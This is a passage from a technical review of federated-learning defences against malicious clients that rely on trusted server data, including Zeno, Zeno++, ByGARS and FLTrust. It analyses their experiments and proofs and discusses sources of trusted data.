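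The floor does not depend on the number of trusted examples, and Xie and colleagues conclude that one per round is enough in theory. But Zhao and Wan put Zeno's error at the order of √(*d*/*N*), the same as for the trusted data alone. The more optimistic result is open to doubt because its proof treats the trusted examples as independent of the updates that the server averages, although the server used those same examples to choose the updates. If all four images happen to show cats, an update that improves the model on cats and damages it on everything else will get a high score. The attacker does not have to predict which images will be drawn, because it can have each of its clients favour a different class. One trusted image per round worked in practice, but only in a test with 8 label-flipping clients out of 20.

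When clients' data differ, Xie and colleagues keep Zeno's assumption of an unbiased trusted loss by supposing that the server holds the entire dataset and gives each client a different part. This makes sense for volunteer computing, where clients contribute only processing power, but not for federated learning. In a test of this case, Zeno made reasonable progress and did much better than Krum, but the test does not show how Zeno would perform with a small or unrepresentative trusted dataset.

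The guarantee is also weak in this case. Its floor includes the term 4*bG*/*m*, where *G* bounds the expected squared length of any honest gradient. If the server drops a quarter or more of the updates, this term is at least *G*. The squared length of the overall gradient cannot exceed *G*, so the guarantee is then trivial.

### Filtering by distance from the reference update

Cao and Lai, in *Distributed Gradient Descent Algorithm Robust to an Arbitrary Number of Byzantine Attackers*, avoid computing a separate loss for each client. (This is a different Cao from the one behind FLTrust.) The server computes one reference update *g₀* from a fixed trusted dataset and accepts a client's update *gᵢ* if

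$$\lVert g_i - g_0 \rVert \le \xi\,\lVert g_0 \rVert$$

The server then averages the accepted updates with its own, weighting each by the amount of data behind it. A small ξ limits what an attacker can do but makes the server reject more honest updates. In a test on linear regression, Cao and Lai used 1,000 trusted examples and ξ = 0.27. At that value, an accepted update must point within about 15 degrees of the reference update and have nearly the same length.

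In that test, 90 of 100 clients reversed their gradients, and the filter still did better than training on the trusted data alone. The server did not need to know how many clients were malicious. If it knows an upper limit *p* on that number, it can also keep only the *m* − *p* closest updates, which gives a better guarantee but not always better results. With 60 malicious clients and *p* set to 75, the limit helped against random gradients, some of which had passed the distance test. It made results worse against reversed gradients, because the distance test had already removed those and the limit removed only honest updates.

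Cao and Lai also compared their filter with Zeno on pairs of image classes, with 50 clients and 200 trusted images. With 30 malicious clients, their filter did better when Zeno averaged only 5 updates. When Zeno averaged 20, the true number of honest clients, the two did about equally well. Their filter's advantage thus came from not having to choose how many updates to average.

Late in training, however, the filter can reject honest updates. Near the optimum, the true gradient is close to zero, so the reference update and the honest updates are mostly sampling noise. In a model with many parameters, two independent noise vectors are nearly perpendicular, so the distance between them is greater than the length of either. Any ξ below 1 then rejects nearly all honest updates, which leaves the server training on its own data.

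### Zeno++ and asynchronous training

All these rules assume that the server waits for every client before it updates the model. In asynchronous training, the server applies each update as soon as it arrives, so it has no other updates to rank it against. One malicious client can also send many updates in a row. Xie, Koyejo and Gupta's *Zeno++* (2019) therefore replaces the ranking with a fixed threshold.

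To save time, the server also approximates the fall in trusted loss instead of computing it. For a small step, the fall is about γ times the inner product of the client's gradient *u* and the trusted gradient *v*. The server rescales *u* to the length of *v* and accepts it if

$$\gamma \langle v, u \rangle - \rho\,\lVert u \rVert^2 \ge -\gamma\varepsilon$$

It recomputes *v* only occasionally, after every ten accepted updates in the experiments. Since *u* and *v* have the same length, the condition depends only on the angle θ between them and on the length of *v*:

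$$\cos\theta \ge \frac{\rho}{\gamma} - \frac{\varepsilon}{\lVert v \rVert^2}$$

With the values that Xie and colleagues used (γ = 0.1, ρ = 0.002 and ε = 0.1), the right-hand side falls below −1 when *v* is shorter than about 0.31. Every update then passes, even one that points in exactly the wrong direction. The rescaling limits the damage from each such update, but not the total damage from a long series of them.

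The proof for Zeno++ allows the trusted loss to be biased, as long as the expected squared distance between the trusted gradient and the true gradient stays below some bound. This is more realistic for federated learning than assuming an unbiased loss, but the bound appears in the final error, so a poor trusted dataset still makes the guarantee worse.

In the CIFAR-10 tests, the server held 2,500 trusted images, far more than the hundred or so that FLTrust needs. With 8 of 10 clients sending their gradients multiplied by −10, Zeno++ trained more slowly but clearly did better than training on the trusted images alone. It rejected about half of the honest updates. Kardam, an earlier defence for asynchronous training, rejected nearly 99% of the honest updates and did worse than training on the trusted images alone. Tests of such filters should report how many honest updates they reject as well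 as how many malicious ones they catch.

### Leaving out one update at a time

Zeno tests each update on its own. *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (Fang et al., 2019) instead tests how much each update changes the combined result, which is closer to the original spam defence. The server applies an aggregation rule, such as the median, to all the updates, then again with each update left out in turn. An update's impact is the error rate on trusted data with the update included, minus the error rate without it. The server removes the *c* updates with the highest impact, where *c* is an upper limit on the number of malicious clients, and combines the rest. A second version uses the loss instead of the error rate, and a third removes every update that either of the first two would remove.

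They tested these rules with a simple digit classifier, 100 trusted images and 100 clients, of which 20 were malicious. The attacks were their own, designed to defeat either Krum or the trimmed mean. The table gives the final model's error rates:

| Aggregation rule | Attack designed for | No attack | No removal | Removal by error rate | Removal by loss | Removal by either |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
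| Krum | Krum | 14% | 72% | 62% | 58% | 48% |
| Trimmed mean | Trimmed mean | 12% | 23% | 21% | 12% | 12% |
| Median | Trimmed mean | 13% | 19% | 25% | 13% | 14% |
| Median | Krum | 13% | 17% | 21% | 20% | 19% |

Removal by loss completely undid the attack on the trimmed mean, but Krum remained badly damaged. In the last row, all three versions made the median worse because they removed honest updates.

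The loss probably works better than the error rate because it is a finer measure. With 100 trusted images, the error rate moves in steps of one percentage point, and leaving out one client in 100 will often not change it. Krum probably does poorly for a different reason, which is that it returns a single update, so leaving out any of the others usually changes nothing. The attack on Krum also makes the malicious updates nearly identical. If the server leaves out the one that Krum chose, Krum can choose a near copy instead, so neither appears to have any impact. Testing updates one at a time is therefore a poor defence against clients that work together.

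### Learning a reputation for each client

*ByGARS* (Regatti, Chen and Gupta, 2020) multiplies each client's gradient by a reputation weight, which may be negative, rather than discarding any client. The server learns these weights from trusted data. In each round, it tries out a step with the current weights and computes the gradient of the trusted data's loss at the resulting model. It then raises the weights of clients whose gradients agree with this gradient and lowers the other weights. After repeating this a few times, it takes the actual step.

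A faster version, ByGARS++, adjusts each weight only once per round:

$$q_i \leftarrow (1-a)\,q_i + a\,\langle u_i, \nabla \ell(w) \rangle$$

Here *qᵢ* is the client's reputation and *a* sets how quickly the influence of past rounds fades. If a malicious client always sends the honest gradient multiplied by some number κ, its reputation settles at a value proportional to κ. The server multiplies the client's gradient by this reputation, so the client's contribution is proportional to κ², which is never negative. A client that reverses its gradient (negative κ) therefore helps training. Both versions did as well on CIFAR-10 with all 8 clients reversing their gradients as they did without an attack, using 250 trusted examples at the server.

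The convergence proof covers only attackers of this kind, whose multiplier may be random but must come from a fixed distribution. ByGARS++ saves time by applying the weights from earlier rounds and updating them afterwards, which an attacker could exploit by changing its behavior. A client can behave well until it has a good reputation and then send a harmful gradient, which the server applies at full weight before checking it. A client with a negative reputation can do harm by sending an honest gradient, because the server will subtract it.

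ByGARS++ also failed against the attack described earlier that sends a slightly shifted honest mean, which does not fit the proof's assumption. When 4 of the 8 clients used this attack, ByGARS++ could not train a good model on MNIST or CIFAR-10. The slower ByGARS, which checks the current gradients before using them, also lost some accuracy, but less than ByGARS++.

### Costs and settings

For *m* clients, the federated rules compare as follows:

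| Rule | Server's main work per round | Must the server limit the number of malicious clients in advance? | Trusted examples in image tests | Largest malicious share in image tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeno | Trusted loss of *m* + 1 models | Yes | 4 new ones per round | 12 of 20 |
| Cao and Lai's filter | One trusted gradient, *m* distances | No | 200 | 30 of 50 |
| Zeno++ | One inner product per update, with an occasional trusted gradient | No | 2,500 | 8 of 10 |
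| Fang and colleagues' rules | *m* + 1 aggregations, each tested on trusted data | Yes | 100 | 20 of 100 |
| ByGARS | Several trusted gradients, each with *m* inner products | No | 250 | 8 of 8 |
| ByGARS++ | One trusted gradient, *m* inner products | No | 250 | 8 of 8 |

The rules that do not take the number of malicious clients as an input have other settings, such as ξ in the distance filter, ρ and ε in Zeno++, and the reputation learning rates in ByGARS. A server cannot easily tune these in advance because the best values depend on an attack it has not yet seen.

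Studies disagree about how much the settings matter. Xie and colleagues report that Zeno works with a wide range of values for *b* and ρ, whereas *Bant* (2025) describes rules that discard low-scoring clients as highly sensitive to their settings. Cao and Lai's comparison supports *Bant*'s view, at least for *b*. *Bant* also criticises Zeno for using its scores only to decide which clients to drop, since an update that is barely accepted counts as much as the best one. FLTrust avoids this by weighting updates according to their direction.

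### Attacks that a loss test misses

A test on trusted data can detect only damage that shows up on that data. If the trusted dataset contains no images of the digit 7, a malicious client can ruin the model's performance on 7s without raising the loss on the trusted data.

Backdoors are harder to defend against, because even a perfectly representative trusted dataset lacks the attacker's trigger, and the server cannot add it without knowing what it is. If a malicious client trains on a mixture of ordinary images and images with the trigger, its update lowers the loss on the trusted data much as an honest update does, so Zeno ranks the two similarly. The spam filter had the same problem with the attack on a single email.

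Comparing gradients instead of losses helps only partly against backdoors. The size penalty in Zeno, the distance limit in Cao and Lai's filter and the rescaling in Zeno++ all make it harder to plant a backdoor by sending one greatly enlarged update. But an attacker with many clients or enough time does not need to enlarge its updates. The tests of these three rules used only attacks that damage the whole model, and the only data poisoning Regatti and colleagues tried was label flipping, so none of these results is evidence that the methods protect against backdoors.

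Bagdasaryan and colleagues examined a closely related defence, which rejects updates whose accuracy on the main task is unusually low. It completely failed to detect their backdoors in image classifiers. Honest clients often had extremely low accuracy too, because each held an uneven mix of classes and trained with a high learning rate. The number of honest clients below any given cutoff grew as the clients' data differed more, and excluding them all would have produced a poor model.

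## FLTrust: weighting updates by agreement with the server's own

Most of the rules above either accept an update or drop it. FLTrust, which Cao and colleagues presented at a security conference in February 2021, instead weights each update by how closely its direction matches that of the reference update. Zeno++ also compares directions and rescales updates to the length of the trusted gradient, so FLTrust's main novelty is the graded weight.

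### The algorithm

After sending out the current model *w*, the server does the following:

1. It computes the reference update *g₀* by training *w* on its trusted dataset exactly as a client would, with the same number of steps, batch size and learning rate.
2. It computes the cosine similarity between each client's update *gᵢ* and the reference update:

$$c_i = \frac{\langle g_i, g_0 \rangle}{\lVert g_i \rVert \, \lVert g_0 \rVert}$$

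The cosine similarity *cᵢ* between client *i*'s update and the reference update is 1 if the two point in the same direction, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. The trust score is *TSᵢ* = max(*cᵢ*, 0), so an update that points away from the reference update gets a score of zero.

3. It rescales each update to the length of the reference update:

$$\bar{g}_i = \frac{\lVert g_0 \rVert}{\lVert g_i \rVert}\, g_i$$

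4. It averages the rescaled updates, weighted by their trust scores, and takes a step of size α:

$$g = \frac{\sum_i TS_i\, \bar{g}_i}{\sum_i TS_i}, \qquad w \leftarrow w + \alpha g$$

An update is a vector, so an attacker can manipulate only its direction and its length. The trust score counters manipulation of the direction, and rescaling counters manipulation of the length. Rescaling also lengthens short updates. Cao and colleagues reason that this dilutes the malicious updates, because short updates are more likely to be honest.

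The combined update cannot be longer than the reference update, whatever the clients send. The rule does not require the number of malicious clients as an input, and it has no acceptance threshold to tune. Unlike FedAvg, it does not weight clients by how much data they hold, so a client gains nothing by overstating that amount. However, a client with 30 examples counts as much as one with 3,000.

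The clients do no extra work, but the server has to run one round of local training and compute one inner product per client. Perifanis and Pavlidis (2026), in *Federated Art Chase*, measured a 6.4% increase in running time over FedAvg in a small simulation. In their version, the server applies the reference update itself if every score is zero, a case the formula leaves undefined.

### A worked example

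Suppose the model has two parameters and the reference update is (3, 4), which has length 5. Clients A and B are honest, while C and D are malicious:

| Client | Update sent | Cosine similarity | Trust score | Rescaled update | Share of weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (4, 3) | 0.96 | 0.96 | (4, 3) | 41% |
| B | (0, 10) | 0.80 | 0.80 | (0, 5) | 34% |
| C | (−30, −40) | −1.00 | 0 | (−3, −4) | 0% |
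| D | (50, 0) | 0.60 | 0.60 | (5, 0) | 25% |

The scores add up to 2.36, so the combined update is

$$\frac{0.96\,(4,3) + 0.80\,(0,5) + 0.60\,(5,0)}{2.36} \approx (2.90,\ 2.92)$$

The plain average of the four updates is (6, −6.75), which moves the second parameter the wrong way.

FLTrust removes client C and shortens client D's update to a tenth of its length. But D still gets a quarter of the weight, because its update is only 53 degrees from the reference update. Without D, the combined update would have been (2.18, 3.91), so D turned it by about 16 degrees.

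### What the scores leave unchecked

FLTrust gives some weight to any update within 90 degrees of the reference update. The score measures only how large the part of an update along the reference is relative to the whole update. In the perpendicular directions, FLTrust just takes a weighted average of the updates.

The server computes the reference update from a few examples, so it misses much of the direction in which the model should move. Clients can supply what is missing through the part of their updates perpendicular to the reference update. An attacker can use the same part for harm, and the server cannot use the reference update to distinguish helpful changes from harmful ones, so some exposure to attack is unavoidable.

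In a model with many parameters, the perpendicular part makes up most of the update. Perifanis and Pavlidis trained the last layer (12,810 parameters) of a pretrained image classifier to recognise ten kinds of sketches. The server had 1,000 trusted images, and the ten clients had differing data. Honest clients had average trust scores of 0.38 to 0.43, and malicious clients had 0.16 to 0.29. A score of 0.4 corresponds to an angle of 66 degrees, at which the perpendicular part is 92% as long as the update. FLTrust never excluded a client, because no score fell to zero in any round.

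With scores like these, coordination among malicious clients matters a great deal. Suppose 80 honest clients score 0.4 and 20 malicious ones score 0.2, which gives the malicious clients 11% of the weight. The combined update moves 0.38 of the reference update's length in the reference direction. If the malicious clients all choose the same perpendicular direction, they also move the combined update 0.11 of that length in the direction they chose. The honest clients have eight times the weight, but if the perpendicular parts of their updates were pure noise, those parts would largely cancel and add only about 0.09.

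The scores also matter only relative to one another, because the server divides each score by their sum. If every client scores 0.01, the server still distributes the full weight among them. FLTrust therefore works when only a minority of clients are honest, but not when none are. When all ten clients in the sketch experiment planted a backdoor, the attack success rate was 50% under FLTrust and 55% under FedAvg. When all ten relabelled circles as donuts, the rate was 98% under both.

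### The results of 2021

Cao and colleagues tested FLTrust on six datasets, two of which contain the same digit images, distributed differently among the clients. They used 100 clients for most datasets, 30 for the activity data and 40 for the tissue images. In the main tests, 20% of the clients were malicious and the server had 100 trusted examples. Every client took one gradient step per round.

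The strongest attack on most of the older rules was the Trim attack, designed to defeat the trimmed mean and the median. It chooses the malicious updates that push the combined update as far as possible in the opposite direction from where it would otherwise go. The table gives the final models' error rates:

| Dataset | FedAvg, no attack | FedAvg, Trim attack | Median, Trim attack | FLTrust, Trim attack |
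|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, similar client data | 4% | 16% | 13% | 4% |
| MNIST, differing client data | 4% | 28% | 43% | 6% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 10% | 90% | 27% | 14% |
| CIFAR-10 | 16% | 81% | 75% | 20% |
| Human activity, from phone sensors | 3% | 32% | 13% | 5% |
| CH-MNIST (tissue images) | 10% | 64% | 44% | 13% |

Under every untargeted attack tested, including one designed against FLTrust, its error was at most four percentage points higher than FedAvg's error without an attack. When there was no attack, FLTrust's error was close to FedAvg's. On CIFAR-10, it was 18%, compared with 16% for FedAvg, 25% for the median and 54% for Krum.

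The tests included one backdoor attack, the Scaling attack of Bagdasaryan and colleagues, which enlarges the malicious updates. Its success rate reached 100% under FedAvg on three of the datasets but never exceeded 3% under FLTrust.

Cao and colleagues also varied the share of malicious clients on MNIST, with data that differed between clients. Under the existing attacks, FLTrust's error stayed close to FedAvg's error without an attack, even when 90% of the clients were malicious. Under the Krum attack, the median's error passed 85% once 40% of the clients were malicious.

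The trusted data in these experiments was favourable because the server's 100 examples were a random sample of the same data that the clients held. *FoggyTrust* (2026) describes the trust scores as brittle when the trusted dataset is unrepresentative, and FLTrust's own tests with biased trusted data, covered later, support this.

### What each step contributes

To find out which parts of the algorithm matter, Cao and colleagues removed or changed them one at a time on MNIST with differing client data. The table gives error rates, and for the Scaling attack also the attack success rate:

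| Variant | No attack | Label flipping | Krum attack | Trim attack | Scaling attack (error / success) | Attack designed for FLTrust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full FLTrust | 5% | 5% | 5% | 6% | 5% / 0% | 6% |
| Trusted data alone, no clients | 21% | – | – | – | – | – |
| Negative scores kept | 28% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 94% / 8% | 90% |
| No rescaling | 5% | 6% | 6% | 8% | 94% / 8% | 6% |
| Only long updates rescaled | 6% | 6% | 6% | 6% | 6% / 1% | 6% |
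| Reference update added to the average | 7% | 8% | 9% | 10% | 8% / 1% | 94% |

Training on the 100 trusted images without any clients gives an error of 21%. Adding the clients cuts the error to about a quarter of that, even when a fifth of them are attacking. Cao and colleagues report the baseline without clients only for this dataset.

**Negative scores.** FLTrust must set negative scores to zero because it divides by the sum of the scores, which negative scores reduce. The negative weight itself makes a reversed update point the right way again, which is how ByGARS benefits from reversed gradients. In the worked example, keeping client C's score of −1 reduces the sum from 2.36 to 1.36, and the combined update becomes (7.24, 8.00), more than twice as long as the reference update. A second client like C reduces the sum to 0.36 and produces (35.7, 41.3). With a third, the sum becomes negative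 and the model moves backwards, by (−24.8, −29.5). The 28% error without an attack probably has the same cause, since honest clients with unusual data can also have negative scores.

**Rescaling.** Leaving out the rescaling makes little difference except under the Scaling attack, where the error rises to 94%. The attack's success rate is only 8%, so the enlarged updates wrecked the model instead of planting the backdoor. The attack designed for FLTrust always sends updates of the same length as the reference update, so it never exploits the missing step, and the 6% error in the last column doesn't show that FLTrust could do without rescaling.

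Shortening long updates provides nearly all of the benefit. Stretching the short ones as well lowers the error by at most one percentage point, which is too little to show that it helps.

**Adding the reference update.** Cao and colleagues advise against including the reference update in the average with a trust score of 1, because the trusted dataset is small and its update takes weight away from the honest clients. This explains why the error rises by a few points under most attacks, but not why it reaches 94% under the attack designed for FLTrust, since the extra update takes weight from the malicious clients too. In the worked example, client D's share would fall from 25% to 18%. These results are a good reason to leave the reference update out, but it is unclear why including it causes such a large error under that attack.

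### Later tests by other researchers

The benchmark by Zhang and colleagues confirms that FLTrust defends well against update poisoning. It had the highest average accuracy of all the defences across the attacks, data distributions and training methods, with 92.0% on MNIST and 72.0% on CIFAR-10. When the share of malicious clients on MNIST rose from 10% to 48%, FLTrust's accuracy fell by only about 1%, while Krum's fell by about 35%. *XFED* describes a new attack that outperformed existing ones on the Purchase dataset against every defence except FLTrust.

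FLTrust has had mixed results against backdoors. In Zhang and colleagues' tests of data poisoning, which were mostly backdoor attacks, it had the lowest average attack success rate on MNIST, at 18.8%. But on CIFAR-10 its rate was 46.3%, not far below the 57.9% for a plain average. Multi-Krum, which uses no trusted data, had a rate of 8.6% on CIFAR-10.

The 2021 results were much better because the Scaling attack depends on enlarging updates, which rescaling undoes. Attacks such as BadNets don't need enlarged updates, and their backdoors can sit in the part of an update that is perpendicular to the reference update, even when the update as a whole agrees reasonably well with it, so a server should not rely on FLTrust alone to protect against backdoors.

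Perifanis and Pavlidis had more success. In their main tests, malicious clients added a trigger to 20% of their images and did not enlarge their updates:

| Malicious clients | Malicious share of weight, FedAvg | Malicious share of weight, FLTrust | Attack success, FedAvg | Attack success, FLTrust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 10 | 34% | 18% | 21.9% | 1.8% |
| 5 of 10 | 50% | 27% | 31.3% | 4.0% |

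Attack success fell by much more than the malicious clients' weight did, which Perifanis and Pavlidis take as a sign that rescaling also helped. However, with five malicious clients, the success rate under FLTrust was still rising when training stopped, from 3.0% after 40 rounds to 4.0% after 50. They conclude that FLTrust slows the backdoor substantially but does not eliminate it. The test conditions favoured FLTrust. Clients could change only the last layer, which slowed the backdoor even under FedAvg, and the server had ten times as many trusted images as in the 2021 tests.

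The worst results for FLTrust come from medical data. Molodtsov, Medyakov and colleagues (2025), in *Trial and Trust*, the paper that introduced the Bant method, trained a model to detect an irregular heartbeat, atrial fibrillation, in electrocardiograms from five hospitals. Each hospital was one client, and the trusted data for Bant were 100 recordings from a separate public collection. They measured performance by the square root of sensitivity times specificity, which is 1 for a perfect detector:

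| Attack | FLTrust | Bant |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 60% of clients flip labels | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| 80% send the honest average times −0.5 | 0.06 | 0.95 |
| 40% send a slightly shifted honest average | 0.02 | 0.95 |

The failure against reversed gradients is surprising. If the reference update agrees with the honest average, a reversed copy of that average has a negative cosine similarity with the reference update, and FLTrust ignores it. For the attack to work, the reference update and the honest average must have disagreed in many rounds. FLTrust would then have excluded honest updates and accepted reversed ones, scaling them up to the reference update's length.

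Molodtsov and colleagues attribute the failure to FLTrust relying on an honest majority, but the algorithm does not require one. Trusted recordings that differ from the hospitals' own could have caused the disagreement. But Bant did well with its trusted recordings, so if FLTrust used the same ones, this difference cannot be the whole explanation. Bant scores each update by how much it lowers the loss on the trusted data, which for small steps has the same sign as the cosine similarity. Bant also carries over part of each client's weight from earlier rounds and used a different optimiser, so the comparison does not isolate the cause. The result is still a good reason for a server with trusted data from an outside source to measure how well its reference update agrees with clients it knows to be honest.

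### The theorem

Cao and colleagues also offer a proof that FLTrust ends up close to the best possible model *w*\* however many clients are malicious. For clients that take one gradient step per round, the theorem states that after *t* rounds, with probability at least 1 − δ,

$$\lVert w^t - w^* \rVert \le (1-\rho)^t\, \lVert w^0 - w^* \rVert + \frac{12\alpha\Delta_1}{\rho}$$

where

$$\rho = 1 - \left(\sqrt{1 - \frac{\mu^2}{4L^2}} + 24\alpha\Delta_2 + 2\alpha L\right), \qquad \Delta_1 = \sigma_1 \sqrt{\frac{2}{N}}\,\sqrt{d \ln 6 + \ln(3/\delta)}$$

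*N* is the number of trusted examples, *d* is the number of parameters, and σ₁ describes the noise in the gradient of a single example. μ and *L* are lower and upper limits on the curvature of the loss. The second noise term, Δ₂, also grows roughly with √(*d*/*N*). The first part of the bound is meant to shrink as training continues, leaving the second part as the final error.

The theorem assumes that the loss is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards in every direction and has a single minimum, which is not true of neural networks. It also assumes that every client's data and the trusted data come from the same distribution. None of the six experiments meets both conditions. The activity classifier is a logistic regression, whose loss is convex, but its clients are 30 people who move differently, so their data differ. The clients in the first MNIST test have similar data, but the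 model is a neural network.

Even if the assumptions held, the bound would be too loose to explain the results. With 100 trusted examples and 100,000 parameters, Δ₁ is about 60σ₁. The digit classifier in the experiments has more than 100,000 parameters, and each reference update used only 32 of the 100 examples. Reducing Δ₁ to σ₁ would take about 360,000 trusted examples, six times the size of the MNIST training set. Zhao and Wan's criticism of earlier methods therefore applies here too.

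There is also an error in the theorem. The first part of the bound shrinks only if 1 − ρ is below 1, and it never is. The proof sets the step size to α = μ/(2*L*²), which makes 2α*L* equal to μ/*L*. Writing *x* for μ/*L*, which lies between 0 and 1,

$$1 - \rho \;\ge\; \sqrt{1 - \frac{x^2}{4}} + x \;\ge\; 1 - \frac{x^2}{4} + x \;>\; 1$$

The bound therefore grows in every round, even with unlimited trusted data. Changing the step size α does not help, because the same proof gives a factor above 1 for every positive α.

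The problem starts with the proof's first step, which bounds the distance between the combined update and the true gradient. Even with a perfect reference update, this bound allows an error of twice the gradient's length. An update that points directly opposite the gradient can have an error of that size, so the bound doesn't guarantee that the model makes progress.

Even a more careful proof could not establish the claim for an arbitrary number of malicious clients. Suppose all the clients are malicious, the reference update is perfect, and the loss is half the squared distance to the optimum. The clients all send the same update, at an angle just under 90 degrees to the reference update. Their trust scores are tiny but positive, so FLTrust gives them all the weight and rescales their updates to the length of the reference update. With α = ½, the model's distance from the optimum grows by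 about 12% per round. A valid guarantee would have to assume that honest clients receive some minimum share of the total trust score.

Later work has relaxed the assumptions. *Secure and Fault Tolerant Decentralized Learning* (2020) adapts the proof to a defence that tests each client by its own criterion, which allows clients' data to differ, but it keeps strong convexity and the same step size. Molodtsov and colleagues do without convexity. They analyse AutoBant, a variant of Bant in which the server searches in each round for the client weights that minimise the loss on its trusted data. They require only one honest client per round and bound the average squared gradient during training. The part of the bound that remains after long training is

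$$3\delta_1 + 2\zeta(N)$$

plus an error from searching for the weights only approximately. Here δ₁ measures how much the honest clients' gradients differ from the overall gradient, and ζ(*N*) shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/*N*. This guarantee fits federated learning much better than FLTrust's, but it does not predict which method will do better in a given test. When 60% of the hospitals flipped their labels, AutoBant scored 0.79 and FLTrust 0.95.

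## Where a server can get trusted data

Researchers disagree about whether a server can have trusted data. Cao and colleagues, who proposed FLTrust, think a server can usually get about 100 hand-labelled examples, and they cite Google employees typing on Gboard as one source. *XFED* accepts that a trusted dataset helps against poisoning but objects on principle that federated learning "prohibits the server from storing any client data". In *FLShield*, Kabir, Song and colleagues (2023) also see a conflict with the fundamentals of federated learning, and add that clean server data is often impractical. In *LiD-FL*, Liu, Shan and colleagues (2025) object mainly on practical grounds, writing that such data is unavailable where privacy matters and that a representative set is hard to gather.

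The objection in principle applies only to data taken from clients. Clients keep their data to themselves to protect the people it describes, and text that employees write for the trusted dataset exposes none of those people. Liu and colleagues define the server as holding no data, which would rule out employees' text too, but this definition describes the usual set-up and gives no reason to forbid data from elsewhere.

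The clients' own data would match best, but the server is not allowed to collect it. FLTrust's main tests used a random sample of client data, which a real server could get only by asking the clients for it. Dou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning*, consider it "challenging, if not impossible" for a server to know the distribution of data it cannot see.

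The possible sources differ in cost, in how closely they are likely to match the clients' data, and in how easily an attacker could tamper with them. Of the cases below, only Gboard is a real deployment, and the others are experiments or proposals.

### Staff and paid labellers

Cao and colleagues do not say whether Google uses its employees' typing to judge clients' updates or only to develop and test the model.

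Trusted data is easy to collect for a keyboard's next-word prediction, because anyone can produce examples by typing and the next word serves as the label. If employees supply the examples, an attacker would need an accomplice on the staff to poison them. However, employees may not type like users in general. For instance, languages that few employees speak may be missing altogether.

Labelling digits also takes little time. At ten seconds per label, 100 labels take 17 minutes. But the server still needs a source of images to label. If it hires anonymous workers online, the attacker could be one of them, so it would be sensible to have two people label each example independently. A hundred examples also cover each class less well when there are many classes. FEMNIST, a handwriting dataset often used in this field, has 62 kinds of character, which leaves fewer than two examples of each on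 average.

For a hospital network, each trusted example is a patient's scan or recording with a specialist's diagnosis. At five minutes per diagnosis, a specialist can label 100 examples in about one working day, which is still affordable. Getting the scans or recordings is harder, because the company or university that runs the server may have no patients.

Banks that predict loan defaults may have to wait years for labels, because the label is whether the borrower repaid. Paying more does not shorten the wait, and lending conditions may have changed by the time the labels arrive.

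One of the participating hospitals or banks could supply the examples, if the law and its patients or customers allow it. Its equipment and population would then determine which updates from the others look normal, and if the institution were malicious, it would control the defence. Taking a few examples from every institution spreads this influence but also gives each malicious one a chance to put poisoned examples in the trusted dataset.

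### Volunteers and public collections

*Enhancing Robustness of Federated Learning via Server Learning* names test clients and beta users as possible sources of trusted data. These users run the product on real devices, so their data should be closer to the clients' data than staff-produced data would be, and their consent resolves the privacy objection.

Beta users tend to be enthusiasts, though, and asking people for data can change what they produce. Perifanis and Pavlidis describe such a change in a live demonstration, where participants drew sketches for a model trained on drawings from Quick, Draw!, an online game. They warn that the new drawings differ from the game's because participants use another input device, have no time limit, and vary in line thickness and where they draw on the canvas.

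Attackers can also join an open beta programme, since anyone who can register fake clients can probably register fake volunteers. Inviting clients at random does not solve this, because if 30% of clients are malicious, about 30% of the invitations will go to them. The server needs volunteers whose identity it can check by some means other than client registration.

Public collections cost almost nothing and sometimes come with expert labels, which makes them attractive in medicine. The tests of Bant used 100 heart recordings from such a collection. An attacker can download the same collection, so the server should at least keep secret which examples it picked. If the collection was scraped from the web, the server also has to screen it for poison. The collection's classes may also differ from those in the clients' data. In one of the tests in *Enhancing Robustness of Federated Learning via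 Server Learning*, the clients held CIFAR-10 photographs and the server held 900 photographs from STL-10, a public dataset with nearly the same classes but no frog class.

### Data kept from an earlier training stage

Many developers take a model pretrained on a large public dataset, train it centrally on examples of the task, and use federated learning only to adapt it to data they cannot collect. Perifanis and Pavlidis observe that these developers already have suitable examples and can keep some as the trusted dataset with almost no extra effort.

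Perifanis and Pavlidis tested this in a tutorial for a summer school in October 2026, the source of the sketch results in the previous section. They first trained a small image classifier centrally on 40,000 Quick, Draw! sketches in ten classes, reaching 97.5% accuracy on new sketches. The server kept 1,000 sketches, 100 per class. Ten clients then trained the model's last layer for 50 rounds on other sketches, which the researchers had selected because the model did badly on them.

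The backdoor results given earlier used these retained sketches as the trusted data. With five malicious clients, for example, FLTrust cut the backdoor's success rate from 31.3% to 4.0%, and accuracy on ordinary sketches stayed within 0.2 percentage points of its level without an attack. With all ten clients malicious, FLTrust gave no real protection.

In a second attack, malicious clients relabelled all their circles as donuts. The success rate here is the share of circles that the final model classified as donuts:

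| Malicious clients | Share of all circles they held | Attack success, FedAvg | Attack success, FLTrust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 10 | 2% | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| 3 of 10 | 64% | 12.6% | 0.8% |
| 5 of 10 | 21% | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| 10 of 10 | 100% | 97.8% | 97.8% |

The model confused 0.6% of circles with donuts even without an attack, so attacks by one or five malicious clients had no effect. Three malicious clients had more effect than five because the three held most of the circles. The number of malicious clients can therefore be a poor measure of the threat when clients' data differ.

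Perifanis and Pavlidis note that they ran each configuration only once, that their attackers did not adapt to the defence, and that the trusted sketches came from the same distribution as the evaluation sketches, which favours the defence.

That last point also weakens the finding that FLTrust did not reduce accuracy. The evaluation used sketches like those from the central stage, and the model already scored 97.66% on them before any client took part. After fifty rounds of ordinary federated training, it scored 97.64%. A server that ignored every update would have done just as well and avoided the backdoor. The clients' updates produced a measurable gain only on their own difficult sketches, where training accuracy rose from 90.3% to 91.5% under FedAvg. Perifanis and Pavlidis do not report this figure for FLTrust, so it is unclear whether the defence preserved that gain.

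Developers add a federated stage to learn what their central data lack, so examples retained from those data lack it too. If clients' data contain a new drawing style or slang word, updates from honest clients that have learned it may agree poorly with the reference update.

A developer should also set the trusted examples aside before the central stage. Perifanis and Pavlidis drew theirs from a fresh random split of the central data, so the model had already trained on about four in five of them. A model that has memorised its trusted examples makes almost no errors on them, so the reference update contains little information. That was probably not a problem here, because the model did almost equally well on sketches it had trained on and new ones, but a larger model might memorise far more.

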